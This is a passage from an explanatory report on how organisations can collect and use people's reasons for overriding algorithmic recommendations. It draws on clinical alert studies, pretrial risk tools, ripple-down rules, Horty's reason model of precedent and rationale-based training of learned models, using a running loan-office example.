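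*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of friction on 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures. Some only had to say whether each figure was right, while others also had to supply the correct value if they said it was wrong. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The AI's figures were wrong in four of the seven scored tables. If more had been wrong, the missed errors would have mattered more. Finding a correct value is also a different burden from writing a reason, so the experiment supports the general point about friction but doesn't measure the effect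 of requiring a reason.

An organisation can avoid tilting people towards agreement by asking for a reason whether they accept or override a recommendation. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One, for example, cited invented references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. The students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but only half had to justify every decision in writing. Those students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among the others. They also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, but this difference could be due to chance.

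Requiring reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing may therefore suit an office that expects a shift, since it makes people more willing to reject bad recommendations. But the students each made only eight decisions, on one occasion, and half the suggestions were flawed. Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without, a difference of about 22 seconds per decision. For a loan office with 500 recommendations a month, that would add about three hours of work. The office could reduce this by asking for reasons for every override and a random tenth of acceptances, provided officers find out which cases are in the sample only after they have decided.

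### When to ask

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed an alert used at 15 American primary care clinics. It recommended starting a blood pressure drug or raising the dose for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert blocked the screen when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. The designers chose this moment because it was the only one that fitted every doctor's routine and still let the doctor prescribe.

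Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts. In 88% of these overrides, they chose one of three codes to indicate that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Doctors normally do these things during a visit, and the visit had hardly begun. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

Asking this early also makes it hard to tell disagreement from delay. In the trial of the alert, doctors who saw it placed orders that matched its recommendation for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors who didn't see it. Some of the 742 overrides probably came from doctors who later placed a similar order from another screen. A system that treated every override as a rejection of the drug would misclassify those cases.

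Blocking the screen may also cause mistakes. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by accident. In one, the patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on the visit summary.

If the question comes much later, people have more information but may have forgotten what they were thinking. In the loan office, a good moment would be when the officer files the decision, after she has met the applicant but before she starts on the next case. A clinic could accept "not yet" at the start of a visit and ask again at the end, but it would have to limit how often doctors could give that answer. Doctors postponed 182 of the kidney alerts by clicking "remind me next visit", which required no reason, and they postponed 18 of those more than once. Samal and colleagues think some doctors may have been short of time and others may have been avoiding the question.

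An office could also ask officers for their view of a case before showing them the recommendation. But in Noti and Chen's study, workers came to imitate the algorithm even in the predictions they made before seeing its recommendation.

### What form the answer takes

The same officer, declining the same plant worker, would give a different answer to each kind of question.

| Form | Officer's answer | Advantage | Drawback |
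|---|---|---|---|
| Reason code | "Local knowledge" | Takes seconds, and the office can count it | Hides the fact that prompted it |
| Free text | "Plant closed in March and he hasn't found work" | Can report things the designers didn't foresee | Somebody has to read it, and many people leave it blank |
| Marked features | Ticks "employer" and "monthly wages" on the application form | Directs engineers to particular inputs | Can't identify a fact that isn't on the form |
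| Contrast with another case | "Last year's applicant had a job at the plant to go back to" | Makes the officer say what difference mattered | Takes longer, and needs a good comparison |

In the last form, the software shows the officer a similar case that the office decided the other way and asks why the two deserve different treatment. Builders of some early expert systems used this question to write new rules. The question is especially useful after a shift, because an officer who finds no relevant difference between the two files has to look outside them and may then mention the closure. The comparison case must be close, because an officer comparing applicants who differ in ten ways can cite any of those differences as the reason.

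Large hospitals mostly use codes for override reasons, and the results can be very poor. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers every drug alert in two Saudi hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017. Physicians overrode 4.2 million alerts, or about 4,500 a day. Each time, the software prompted them to choose a reason from a menu and then offered a free-text box.

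| | Two Saudi hospitals | American kidney disease alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 4,231,743 (95.2%) | 742 (59.6%) |
| Most common entries, as a share of overrides | "Physician approved override" (43.3%), "No overridden reason selected" (37.7%) | "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (38%), "Will review chart" (25%) |
| Free text | 13,461 entries, of which 68% were meaningless | 98 comments |

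Physicians could hardly have given better answers using the Saudi menu. Apart from "other" and the option of giving no reason, every choice described who had approved, reviewed or judged the matter, such as "Consulted physician, OK received", and none described the patient or the drug. Physicians often had good reasons that the menu didn't capture. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides across ten types of alert and judged 79% appropriate.

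Most of the free text was no better, with entries such as "CCCC" and "Gjgfh". Physicians may have written such entries partly because they received so many alerts. Those in the wards received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered, and a physician who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several alerts about duplicate drugs. Asking for reasons for acceptances as well as overrides would make this worse. If the hospitals' physicians had taken 22 seconds per decision, as the students did, they would have spent almost 900 hours a month writing reasons. The hospitals would have to remove most of the alerts before questions about the rest could be useful.

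A few Saudi comments were still informative. According to one, a patient was struggling with refills due at different times, so the prescriber issued all the prescriptions at once. This reason suggests a change to the duplicate drug rule, and no code on the menu would have conveyed it.

The American comments were much more specific. "Home BP excellent" refers to home readings, which the alert did not use because it relied on measurements from clinic visits. "Angioedema to ACE!" describes a dangerous swelling after taking an ACE inhibitor, the type of drug the alert usually recommended first. The software was supposed to recommend a different type for anyone with a recorded ACE inhibitor allergy, so this patient's reaction was probably missing from the allergy list. "Not PCP" means that the alert had reached someone other than the patient's primary care doctor. The American doctors saw far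 fewer of these alerts, and their menu options concerned the patient's care instead of who had approved the override. However, the settings differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered.

The two forms work best together. An office can start with a short list of codes and a comment box, read a sample of the comments every few months, and add codes for the reasons that come up often. The kidney alert could gain a code for "home readings normal", and the loan office could add one for "local employer closed".

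If the system's output is a number, people can also answer with a number, such as the adjustment for private information that Ibrahim, Kim and Tong ask for in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. A simplified calculation shows how much this can gain over asking for a full forecast. Let τ be the typical effect of the manager's private information on sales, and s the typical random error in her answer. Both are standard deviations. If the shop scales down her answers to allow for their unreliability, the remaining error in its forecast, leaving aside other sources of error, is

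√( τ²s² / (τ² + s²) ).

Suppose τ is 20 units. The manager makes errors of 15 units when she works from data the algorithm already has, and 10 units when she judges the effect of her private information. A full forecast contains both errors, so s is √(15² + 10²), or about 18, and the shop's forecasts are typically off by 13.4 units. An answer about private information alone contains only the second error, and the shop's forecasts are typically off by 8.9 units. If the manager's errors in judging her private information are 20 units instead, the shop's forecasts are off by 15.6 units with a full forecast and 14.1 with the narrower answer, so the choice of question matters much less.

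Goodwin had less success when he asked for adjustments, possibly because people can adjust a forecast for any reason, including a hunch about a trend the algorithm already accounts for. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong ask only for information the algorithm doesn't have, and they feed the answer into the algorithm instead of letting the person set the final forecast. A shop that asks for adjustments should still ask for a reason with each one. If someone writes "add 40 for the festival" instead of just "add 40", the shop can improve that forecast and also learn to put festivals in its data.

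### Follow-up questions from language models

A person who reads "I know the family" can ask what the officer knows. A language model could do the same while the officer still has the file open. This would combine the speed of a reason code with some of the detail of an interview. There seems to be little or no published research on language models that question people about overrides, but work on related tasks suggests where they might fail.

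*Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a system that advises customers about their medicines. Language models tend to take what people tell them at face value, so it is often hard to get them to ask follow-up questions. The model in this system also lacked the information to judge whether a particular allergy mattered. The designers therefore gave it a tool that returns instructions of the form "if the result is X, ask the customer Y". They also recommend showing the model examples of good follow-up questions.

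The loan office could use similar rules. If a reason contains no checkable fact, the model prompts the officer for one. If the reason mentions an event, the model prompts the officer to say when it happened and who else it affects. The office should probably limit the model to one question per override, because each extra question makes overriding more work. The questions should also be open-ended. If the question is "Is this because of the plant closure?", a busy officer can just say yes, and the office will record the model's guess as the officer's reason.

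### Who will read the answer

People write differently for a supervisor than for an engineer. The nurse practitioner in *Learning from Disagreement* had never started the heart drug on his own, and saying so would give the system valuable information. If his manager reads the reasons, he may prefer to write "will discuss with cardiology". *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites studies of police officers and legal professionals who resisted algorithmic tools partly because managers could use them to monitor their work.

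An organisation can reduce this fear by keeping two records. The official reason goes in the file for supervisors and auditors, and a separate, anonymous comment goes to the people who maintain the system. Officers have to write more, and engineers can't ask the writer of an anonymous comment any questions. In an office with four officers, everyone would recognise the author anyway.

A defensive reason is still useful if the office can check it, for example by finding out whether the plant has closed. An organisation can encourage checkable reasons by asking for a fact and its source, such as a conversation, a document or something the officer saw. It should also tell people when their reasons lead to a change, as comments exposing broken hospital alerts have done. Seeing such changes gives people a motive, independent of the auditor, to write something accurate.

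In *State v. Baker*, the New Jersey Supreme Court required a judge to write reasons after an appeal court had ruled. A judge in that position knows what the parties have argued and what the higher court will look for, so the explanation may be a better legal justification but a less reliable record of what the judge thought when making the decision.

### Reasons people don't know

Even someone who wants to be honest may not know what caused their decision. In one of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe how they reach a judgment, and instead offer an explanation that seems plausible.

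The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment may have done something similar. Their most common justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding". Some repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the proposal's flow, without considering whether the change suited a proposal. Others gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion, which might reflect careful thought or none. Yet having to write reasons made the students better at rejecting flawed suggestions. Requiring reasons can therefore improve decisions without producing reasons anyone can learn from, and an organisation should evaluate the two effects separately.

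Officers' limited insight into their own reasoning matters less when the office can check the fact they cite than when designers want to model how officers think. When the cause of a decision matters, the office can compare the reasons officers give with their other decisions. If an officer says she declined an applicant because he had recently changed jobs, but she regularly approves others who have done the same, something else probably influenced her. The office could show her the declined case and an approved one and ask why she decided them differently.

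### People who ignore the system

People don't write reasons for ignoring recommendations they haven't read. In 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts were told to consult a new tool when sentencing, which was meant to identify people who might be suitable for an alternative to the usual sentence. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges routinely ignored the tool. Some didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it, and one didn't know how its recommendations would arrive.

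The judges' reasons had more to do with how the courts worked than with distrust of algorithms. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the risk scores. For people at low or high risk, the tool now recommended only that the judge get more information, usually from a pre-sentence report. In many counties, judges could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. In others, the reports already included a different risk assessment. A report could take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for an extra eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

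These reasons are useful, and the last could have led the commission to stop recommending reports for people facing short sentences. But a judge who never looked at the tool didn't override it in the sense used here, so a form attached to overrides would not have collected that judge's reasons. Pruss learned the reasons by interviewing people about the tool as a whole.

An organisation can check for this problem by recording how often people open a recommendation before they decide. If they rarely do, the number of overrides is weak evidence about the quality of the recommendations, and somebody should interview the people who don't use them. More than half of the judges Pruss spoke to wanted better information at sentencing, such as which treatments work best in cases involving drugs. A form asking why they disagreed with the tool would not have captured this.

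### New Jersey's duty to explain

The New Jersey Revised Statutes require judges to explain their decision when they override a recommendation about whether to release someone or on what conditions. A separate section, *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), requires written findings and reasons whenever a court detains someone before trial.

| Recommendation | If the judge releases the defendant | If the judge detains the defendant |
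|---|---|---|
| Release | No explanation needed for following the recommendation | Written findings and reasons |
| Detain | Written explanation | Written findings and reasons |

When the tool recommends release, the judge has less to write by agreeing than by disagreeing, as in Goodwin's experiment. A judge who gets a recommendation to detain has to write something either way, as Tao and colleagues' students did. The law therefore adds extra work mainly when judges detain people whom the tool would release. There is an argument for adding it there, because Green presents evidence that judges elsewhere often made such overrides and pushed up detention rates.

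The courts enforce the duty, as *Baker* shows, but its effect on judges' decisions is largely unknown. Rengifo and colleagues (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, analysed a random sample of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked for a departure from the recommended level of supervision in 16% of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, making supervision stricter. In 39% of cases, the researchers saw at least one sign that the judge had cut the review short. They looked, for example, at whether the judge openly told the defendant the risk scores and the conditions of release. Judges therefore still departed from recommendations under the new law and didn't always follow its procedures closely, but the study doesn't show whether they would have departed more often, or for worse reasons, without the duty to explain. Comparing cases from before and after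 the law wouldn't settle this either, because the same act created both the duty and the new system of pretrial release.

The section that creates the duty also doesn't require anyone to collect the explanations or send them to the people who maintain the risk assessment, whereas federal courts send theirs to the Sentencing Commission. In New Jersey, an explanation can help an appeals court correct one decision, but unless somebody looks for patterns across the explanations, the next defendant in the same position will get the same recommendation.

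## Representing reasons as exceptions to rules

Once an officer has written "she left work to care for her father", somebody has to put the reason into a form that software can apply to the next applicant. One of the oldest methods is to treat the reason as an exception to the rule that produced the rejected recommendation.

The method was developed in response to problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. From 1984, Garvan ES1 added comments to thyroid test reports at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney to help general practitioners interpret the results. It produced about 6,000 interpretations a year, according to Gaines and Compton in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*. The system grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became hard to maintain because the rules interacted, so a small change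 to one could have large effects elsewhere.

Compton and Jansen (1990) concluded from this experience that the usual way of building expert systems, which was to interview specialists until they had given a complete account of how they reasoned, was mistaken. They claimed that experts justify a conclusion in a particular context rather than report how they reached it. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes how experts at the Garvan would look at a case, make a recommendation and, if prompted, name some features of the case that supported it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave justifications that didn't explain their choices, but Compton and Jansen saw this as the normal form of expertise and designed a method in which the expert only has to say what makes a case different from an earlier one.

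### From a correction to an exception

*Ripple-down rules* are rules arranged in a tree, with exceptions attached to the rules they correct. The tree grows only when somebody rejects a conclusion:

1. The software takes a case down the tree, testing rules as it goes. The last rule whose conditions hold gives the conclusion.
2. The expert rejects the conclusion and enters the right one.
3. The software retrieves the *cornerstone case* of the rule that gave the wrong conclusion, meaning the case that prompted somebody to write that rule. It lists the differences between the two cases.
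4. The expert picks one or more differences that justify the new conclusion.
5. The software turns those differences into the conditions of a new rule, attaches it as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong conclusion, and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

In an example from Gaines and Compton, a rule gave diagnosis 11 to a patient who should have had diagnosis 15. Her record differed from the cornerstone case in three ways: she was marked as sick, she wasn't marked as ovulatory, and one borderline hormone reading was high instead of missing. The expert picked "sick" as the condition of the exception.

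Suppose the loan office had written its software as rules. The software approves applicants by default. Rule 1, from the old handbook, declines anyone with a gap in employment of more than 12 months. Its cornerstone case is a warehouse worker the office turned down years ago. Rule 2 declines anyone else with two or more missed payments. The carer applies, Rule 1 declines her, and the officer objects.

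| | Cornerstone case: warehouse worker | New case: carer |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in employment | 24 months | 26 months |
| Main activity during the gap | Looking for work | Family care |
| In steady work now | No | Yes |
| Missed payments | None | None |
| Existing debts | Large | Large |
| Right decision, according to the officer | Decline | Approve |

The files differ in the first three rows. The officer picks "family care", and the software adds Rule 3. She couldn't have used "no missed payments" on its own, because that is true of both applicants and would have changed the old decision too. The *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) include an example of the same restriction. The tree now looks like this:

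```
Rule 0: always true -> APPROVE
|
+-- unless Rule 1: gap over 12 months -> DECLINE
|   |              (cornerstone: warehouse worker)
|   |
|   +-- unless Rule 3: gap was for family care -> APPROVE
|                      (cornerstone: carer)
|
+-- if Rule 1 doesn't apply,
    unless Rule 2: two or more missed payments -> DECLINE
```

If the warehouse worker reapplied with the same details, he would meet the conditions of Rule 1 but not Rule 3, so the software would still decline him. The carer meets the conditions of both rules, so Rule 3, the exception, decides her case. Applicants without a long gap never reach Rule 3. The officer can therefore add Rule 3 without rereading the rest of the tree, which maintainers of Garvan ES1 could not do.

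The software checks that the exception doesn't change the decision in the old case, but it can't check whether the exception makes sense. It would have accepted "gap of more than 25 months", for example, because that also separates the two applicants. The officer has to choose how general the exception should be, too. If she picked both "family care" and "in steady work now", the office would keep declining carers who hadn't found a job yet. Later officers can correct a poor choice by adding an exception to the exception, and trees can become quite deep this way. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a system for interpreting questions in which the exceptions extend to five levels.

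### The record in pathology laboratories

Rebuilding Garvan ES1 with ripple-down rules took about 550 rules, each simpler than the originals. Gaines and Compton report that experts could add about ten rules an hour, compared with about two a day before. PEIRS, developed around 1990 to interpret pathology reports, was the first such system in routine use. Pathologists built it without a specialist programmer to write the rules, while the laboratory was already using it.

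Its best-known successor is a commercial product called Labwizard. Richards cites estimates that, by about 2009, it had processed 30 million patient reports and 14 laboratories had built about 100 sets of rules with it. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute, even when the set already contained thousands. These figures show that experts will give reasons in this form for years, and most override menus have no comparable record. The figures don't measure how often the comments were right. Pathology also suits the method unusually well, because an expert reviews the reports anyway and can correct a conclusion on the spot.

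Researchers divided the 9,514 thyroid cases into 8,000 for building rules and 1,514 for testing them. They compared the error rates of the expert's rules with those of two algorithms, ID3, which learns decision trees from data, and Induct, which learns ripple-down rules.

| How the rules were made | Rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| By an expert, one correction at a time | 550 | 2.8% |
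| By ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| By Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

The expert's rules and Induct's differ in accuracy by only about 7 of the 1,514 test cases. Induct's rule set is much smaller, but Gaines and Compton point out that the expert was at a disadvantage. The expert wrote each rule in response to one case the system got wrong, whereas the algorithm had statistics on all the cases.

The algorithm, on the other hand, needs thousands of cases with known answers. Gaines and Compton suggest starting with experts when data are scarce and nobody is sure which facts matter, and using induction later to shrink the set of rules. The loan office is still at that starting point with career gaps. In the earlier example, it had only ten repayment records for such applicants, too few for any algorithm to learn much from, but an officer can write an exception after seeing one carer.

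An expert has to keep checking the tree's conclusions, because the tree improves only when somebody spots an error. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt by Compton, Preston and colleagues to reduce this work. Their software records the values seen in cases that followed each path through the tree, and warns when a new case has a value outside that range. In an earlier study that rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the software warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests, with a program in place of the expert, the warnings caught many errors but not all. The loan office's software would warn about the first applicant from a new delivery firm, but not about plant workers after the closure, because their forms look the same as before.

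### Arguments that constrain a learned rule

Experts can also give reasons to an algorithm that learns the rules. Mozina, Zabkar and Bratko proposed this in *Argument based machine learning* (2007). The expert attaches an argument to a particular example, such as "approve, because the gap was for family care". Any rule the algorithm learns to explain that example must include that reason as a condition. The algorithm can add other conditions if they are needed to fit the data.

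Suppose the office has five past decisions that it still considers right:

| Applicant | Gap for family care | Missed payments | How they applied | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | Yes | No | Online | Approve |
| Nurse | Yes | No | In branch | Approve |
| Driver | No | Yes | Online | Approve |
| Baker | Yes | Yes | In branch | Decline |
| Clerk | No | No | In branch | Decline |

Everyone who applied online was approved, and no other single condition fits the data without a mistake, so an algorithm that prefers short rules will learn "applied online, so approve". Once the officer attaches her argument to the carer's example, that rule no longer explains it. The algorithm has to start from "gap for family care" and, because that alone would also approve the baker, add "no missed payments". The resulting rule covers the carer and the nurse and makes no mistakes.

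The officer supplied half of this rule and the other half came from the data, so she didn't have to think of every qualification herself. With ripple-down rules, the office would have added the condition about missed payments only after an officer objected to a loan for somebody like the baker.

However, the argument constrains only the rules that explain the carer's case. The algorithm can still learn "applied online, so approve" to account for the driver, until somebody gives an argument about him too. Asking for arguments about every example would be a lot of work, so the method directs the expert to examples that the algorithm keeps getting wrong. An officer who overrides a recommendation has likewise found an example that needs an argument.

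### Overrides as precedents

Courts have long learned from reasons by treating earlier decisions as precedents. The philosopher John Horty has developed a formal account of this, the *reason model* of precedent. In this model, a later court is bound by how the earlier court ranked the reasons on each side, not by a rule in the earlier decision.

Suppose a decision-maker gives U as the reason for an outcome. Let X⁻ be the set of reasons in the case that favoured the opposite outcome. The decision then ranks a set of reasons W above an opposing set V whenever

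V ⊆ X⁻ and U ⊆ W.

The stated reason outranks all the opposing reasons in that case, separately and together, and it still does when more reasons are added on its side. Later decisions must not contradict this ranking.

The carer had two reasons in her favour, the family care and her steady job, and two against, the gap and her large debts. If the officer approves the loan "because she left work to care for her father", family care alone outranks the gap, the debts and both together. If the office had recorded the approval without a reason, it would know only that family care and a steady job together outweighed the gap and the debts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) uses this weaker inference, which Horty also formalised, as one way to decide which earlier cases are relevant. An earlier case is then relevant only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

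The next applicant also left work to care for a parent and has large debts, but he hasn't found a job. The bare approval doesn't settle his case, because he has one fewer reason in his favour than the previous applicant, but the stated reason means the office should approve his loan unless there is a new reason against it.

Suppose a second officer declines him "because his debts are large". That ranks debts above family care, and the two overrides now conflict.

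| Override | Stated reason | Resulting ranking | Consistent with the carer's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer approves the carer | Family care | Family care above gap and debts | – |
| Second officer declines the next applicant | Large debts | Debts above family care | No |
| The same, if he also has missed payments and the officer cites those | Missed payments | Missed payments above family care | Yes |

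The software can detect this conflict without outcome data and before either reason becomes a general rule. The second officer could look for a relevant difference between the cases, as in the last row. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* a precedent. Or the first officer could admit that she had also relied on the steady job. If she changes her reason to "family care and a steady job", her decision no longer applies to carers without jobs, and both decisions can stand. If neither officer gives way, the office has to decide whose reason prevails.

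Horty proved that following the ranking is equivalent to a practice legal theorists had already described, in which a later court may narrow an earlier rule by adding conditions, provided the narrowed rule still gives the original result in every case decided under it. This closely resembles the cornerstone check in ripple-down rules. But an exception in a tree affects only the cases that reach that branch, whereas a ranking applies to every case in which the same reasons conflict. Each reason therefore guides more of the office's decisions, which also makes the risk greater, since an officer who wrote "family care" in a hurry has committed her colleagues to approving people she never considered. Real courts soften this effect by reinterpreting what an earlier decision stood for, so the wording of a reason may bind them less than it does in the model.

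### Software agents that learn from reasons

Several recent systems use Horty's logic of reasons to correct the behaviour of software agents. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), the agent is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the robot could knock them off, and sometimes fall into the water. By default, the robot must wait if someone is on the bridge and must rescue anyone who is drowning. It can't follow both rules when a person on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person. The rule with the higher priority then defeats the other, and the software removes from the robot's options any action that breaks the winning rule. If neither rule has priority, the robot picks between them at random.

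The robot can learn these rules from a "moral judge", which corrects it by naming what it should have done and why. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype in which each correction either adds a rule or reverses the priority of two existing ones. In simulated tests, the agent learned its obligations from the corrections and acted on them. But the judge was a program that followed fixed rules, so the tests don't show what would happen if several people gave conflicting corrections. An agent that reversed its priorities each time would follow whoever had corrected it last, whereas under the reason model, the conflicting corrections would count as inconsistent.

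Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the approach to AI agents of almost any design, with a therapy chatbot as their main example. One module works out which types of action are permissible, a second chooses the most effective of those, and a third blocks anything impermissible. A human adviser or committee gives feedback in a fixed form, naming the action that was wrong, the situation, the reason it was wrong, and the type of action expected instead. The loan office's override records already contain all of these parts. Jahn and colleagues mention proof-of-concept versions for reinforcement learning and for language models, but a proper evaluation is still to come.

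### Where exceptions fail

An exception can be too narrow to fix the real mistake. The carer's objection was to the handbook's rule about gaps, but Rule 3 leaves that rule in place for everyone else. People who took time off to study or recover from an illness will still be declined until an officer objects on behalf of each group, and the office will seem to be learning steadily while it still applies a rule it has officially dropped. An exception is narrow mainly because it is attached to one branch and applies only to cases that reach it. Long lists of conditions weren't the problem in the thyroid rules, since the expert who rebuilt them used only 1.3 conditions per rule on average.

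In a later version of ripple-down rules, which can give several conclusions for one case, an expert can switch off a bad rule completely by attaching an exception with no conditions. Richards notes that the rule's cornerstone case then loses its conclusion and needs a new one. In the loan office, that would mean reviewing the warehouse worker's case. The review would be worthwhile because his case has protected Rule 1 all along, even though the office turned him down and never learned whether he would have repaid.

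Trees can also force experts to repeat themselves. Suppose another carer applies after a long gap and has three missed payments. Rule 1 applies, then Rule 3, and the software approves her. It never tests Rule 2, which is only for people without a long gap. An officer who objects has to write the condition about missed payments again as an exception to Rule 3. The version with several conclusions avoids some of this repetition but creates another kind, since two rules may give the same wrong conclusion and each then needs an exception. Richards reports that commercial systems copy the exception automatically and that corrections usually go only two or three rules deep, so she doesn't consider repetition a major problem in practice.

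Old exceptions cause more trouble when the world changes. Suppose the plant used to deduct loan repayments from its workers' wages, so an officer added an exception to Rule 2, "employer is the plant, so approve despite missed payments". The exception was sound until the plant closed, but now it approves some of the riskiest applicants in town. Pure ripple-down rules never delete or change a rule, so the exception keeps applying until somebody overrides it.

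The thyroid data show how quickly rules can become less accurate. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 cases, from late 1979 to early 1990, into eight consecutive batches. Rules that the Induct algorithm learned from the first batch were wrong in 4.3% of cases in the second and 14.1% in the fifth. The data were hardest to predict around 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures. The same change would have affected an expert's rules.

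*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalises two ways that legal systems retire precedents. A court with the power to do so can overrule a decision, and a decision may lose its force because the court that made it wrongly ignored a binding precedent. To apply either, the model needs to know when each case was decided and by which court. An office could similarly store a date, an author and the original reason with each exception. A later officer who reads "the plant deducts repayments from wages" knows exactly what to check, which they wouldn't know from "employer is the plant" alone. Some ripple-down systems also count how often each rule has been used and how often experts accepted the result, which would help the office find exceptions that have started to fail.

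Reasons are hardest to represent when they refer to something the system doesn't record. Suppose that after the closure, an officer wants to decline a plant worker with two missed payments. The cornerstone case for the plant exception is an earlier plant worker who was approved with an identical form. The software can't find a difference between the two cases, and it rejects any exception that would change the earlier decision. This check is meant to protect the tree from careless changes, but here it blocks a correct one. It assumes that two people with the same details should always get the same decision, which stops being true under concept shift.

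The officer can work around this by adding a new field to the form, such as "employer has closed". Gaines and Compton regard this as an important advantage of asking experts, who introduced new attributes as they wrote rules for a hospital pathology system. Some were new ranges for existing measurements, which an algorithm could have found with enough data, but no algorithm could have found the others because they were outside the recorded data. Argument-based learning and the reason model also need such a field before they can use the officer's reason. The delivery robot needs one too, since it gets its morally relevant facts from labels that someone has attached to each situation.

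Someone has to fill in a new field for the old cornerstone cases, so the software can check whether the new exception would change their recommendations, and keep the field up to date for every employer in town. If the officer who suggested the field is the only one who remembers to tick it, her colleagues' applicants will still get the old recommendation.

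## Representing reasons as training signals for learned models

Most recommendation systems built today are learned models, which have no tree of rules to which an officer could attach an exception. A learned model consists of weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the model's predictions fit past cases. To use a stated reason, engineers have to change the inputs used in training, the labels on past cases, or the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces.

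### Three things a reason can ask for

| What the reason asks the model to do | Example from the loan office | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Use an existing input differently | "A gap for family care doesn't make her a bad risk" | The weights |
| Take in a fact for which it has no variable | "The town's main employer has closed" | The inputs |
| Pursue another objective | "He's a 12% risk, but otherwise he'll go to a payday lender" | What the office counts as a good decision |

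*Learning from Disagreement* would classify the second reason as a context override. Its judgment type covers the other two, because a doctor with the same facts as the system may read them differently or want something different for the patient. These two need to be separated here because better weights can resolve only a difference in how the facts are read.

The office can often classify a reason by asking the officer for her own estimate of the risk. If the software estimates 12% and she estimates 6% from the same file, she disagrees about the inputs. If she estimates 6% because of something that isn't in the file, the model lacks a variable. If she accepts the 12% and still wants to lend, she has a different objective.

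### Marking the evidence that matters

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) described an early method for the first kind of reason in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They worked with film reviews that a program had to classify as positive or negative. One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews with known labels and highlighted the phrases that supported each label, called *rationales*, marking about eight or nine per review.

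For each rationale, the program made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. Training then required the model to be more confident about the original than about the copy. The model gave each review x a score w·x, the sum of the weights of its words, and a positive score meant a positive review. For a positive review x and its copy v, the extra requirement was

w·x − w·v ≥ μ,

where μ is the drop in score that deleting the phrase should cause. The model could miss this target at a cost, so one careless highlight couldn't dictate the result.

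With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Accuracy was 91.7% when only half of the reviews had rationales, so an office might not need a reason for every case. In a separate timing test, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long when they had to highlight phrases as well as choose a label, and the fourth took more than four times as long.

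Training on the highlighted phrases alone gave lower accuracy than training on everything except the highlights. The facts an officer cites likewise supplement the file but can't replace it.

A highlight also shows where the evidence is but not what it means. Zaidan and colleagues found passages that one annotator had marked as support for a positive verdict and another for a negative one, such as a sentence that mentioned a film's "numerous flaws" before praising it. An officer's tick next to "employer" on the form is similarly ambiguous, so the software should also ask whether the employer makes the loan safer or riskier.

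### Penalising evidence that shouldn't matter

The carer's officer has the opposite complaint, that the model relies on an input it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built that complaint into the loss. Their method uses the *input gradient*, which measures how much a prediction changes when one input changes slightly. Wherever a person has marked an input as irrelevant, the method penalises a large gradient:

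L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where

- n counts the cases, k the possible outcomes and d the inputs;
- yₙₖ is 1 if case n had outcome k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gave to that outcome;
- Aₙ_d is 1 if a person marked input d as irrelevant in case n and 0 otherwise;
- θᵢ are the model's weights, and the last term keeps them small;
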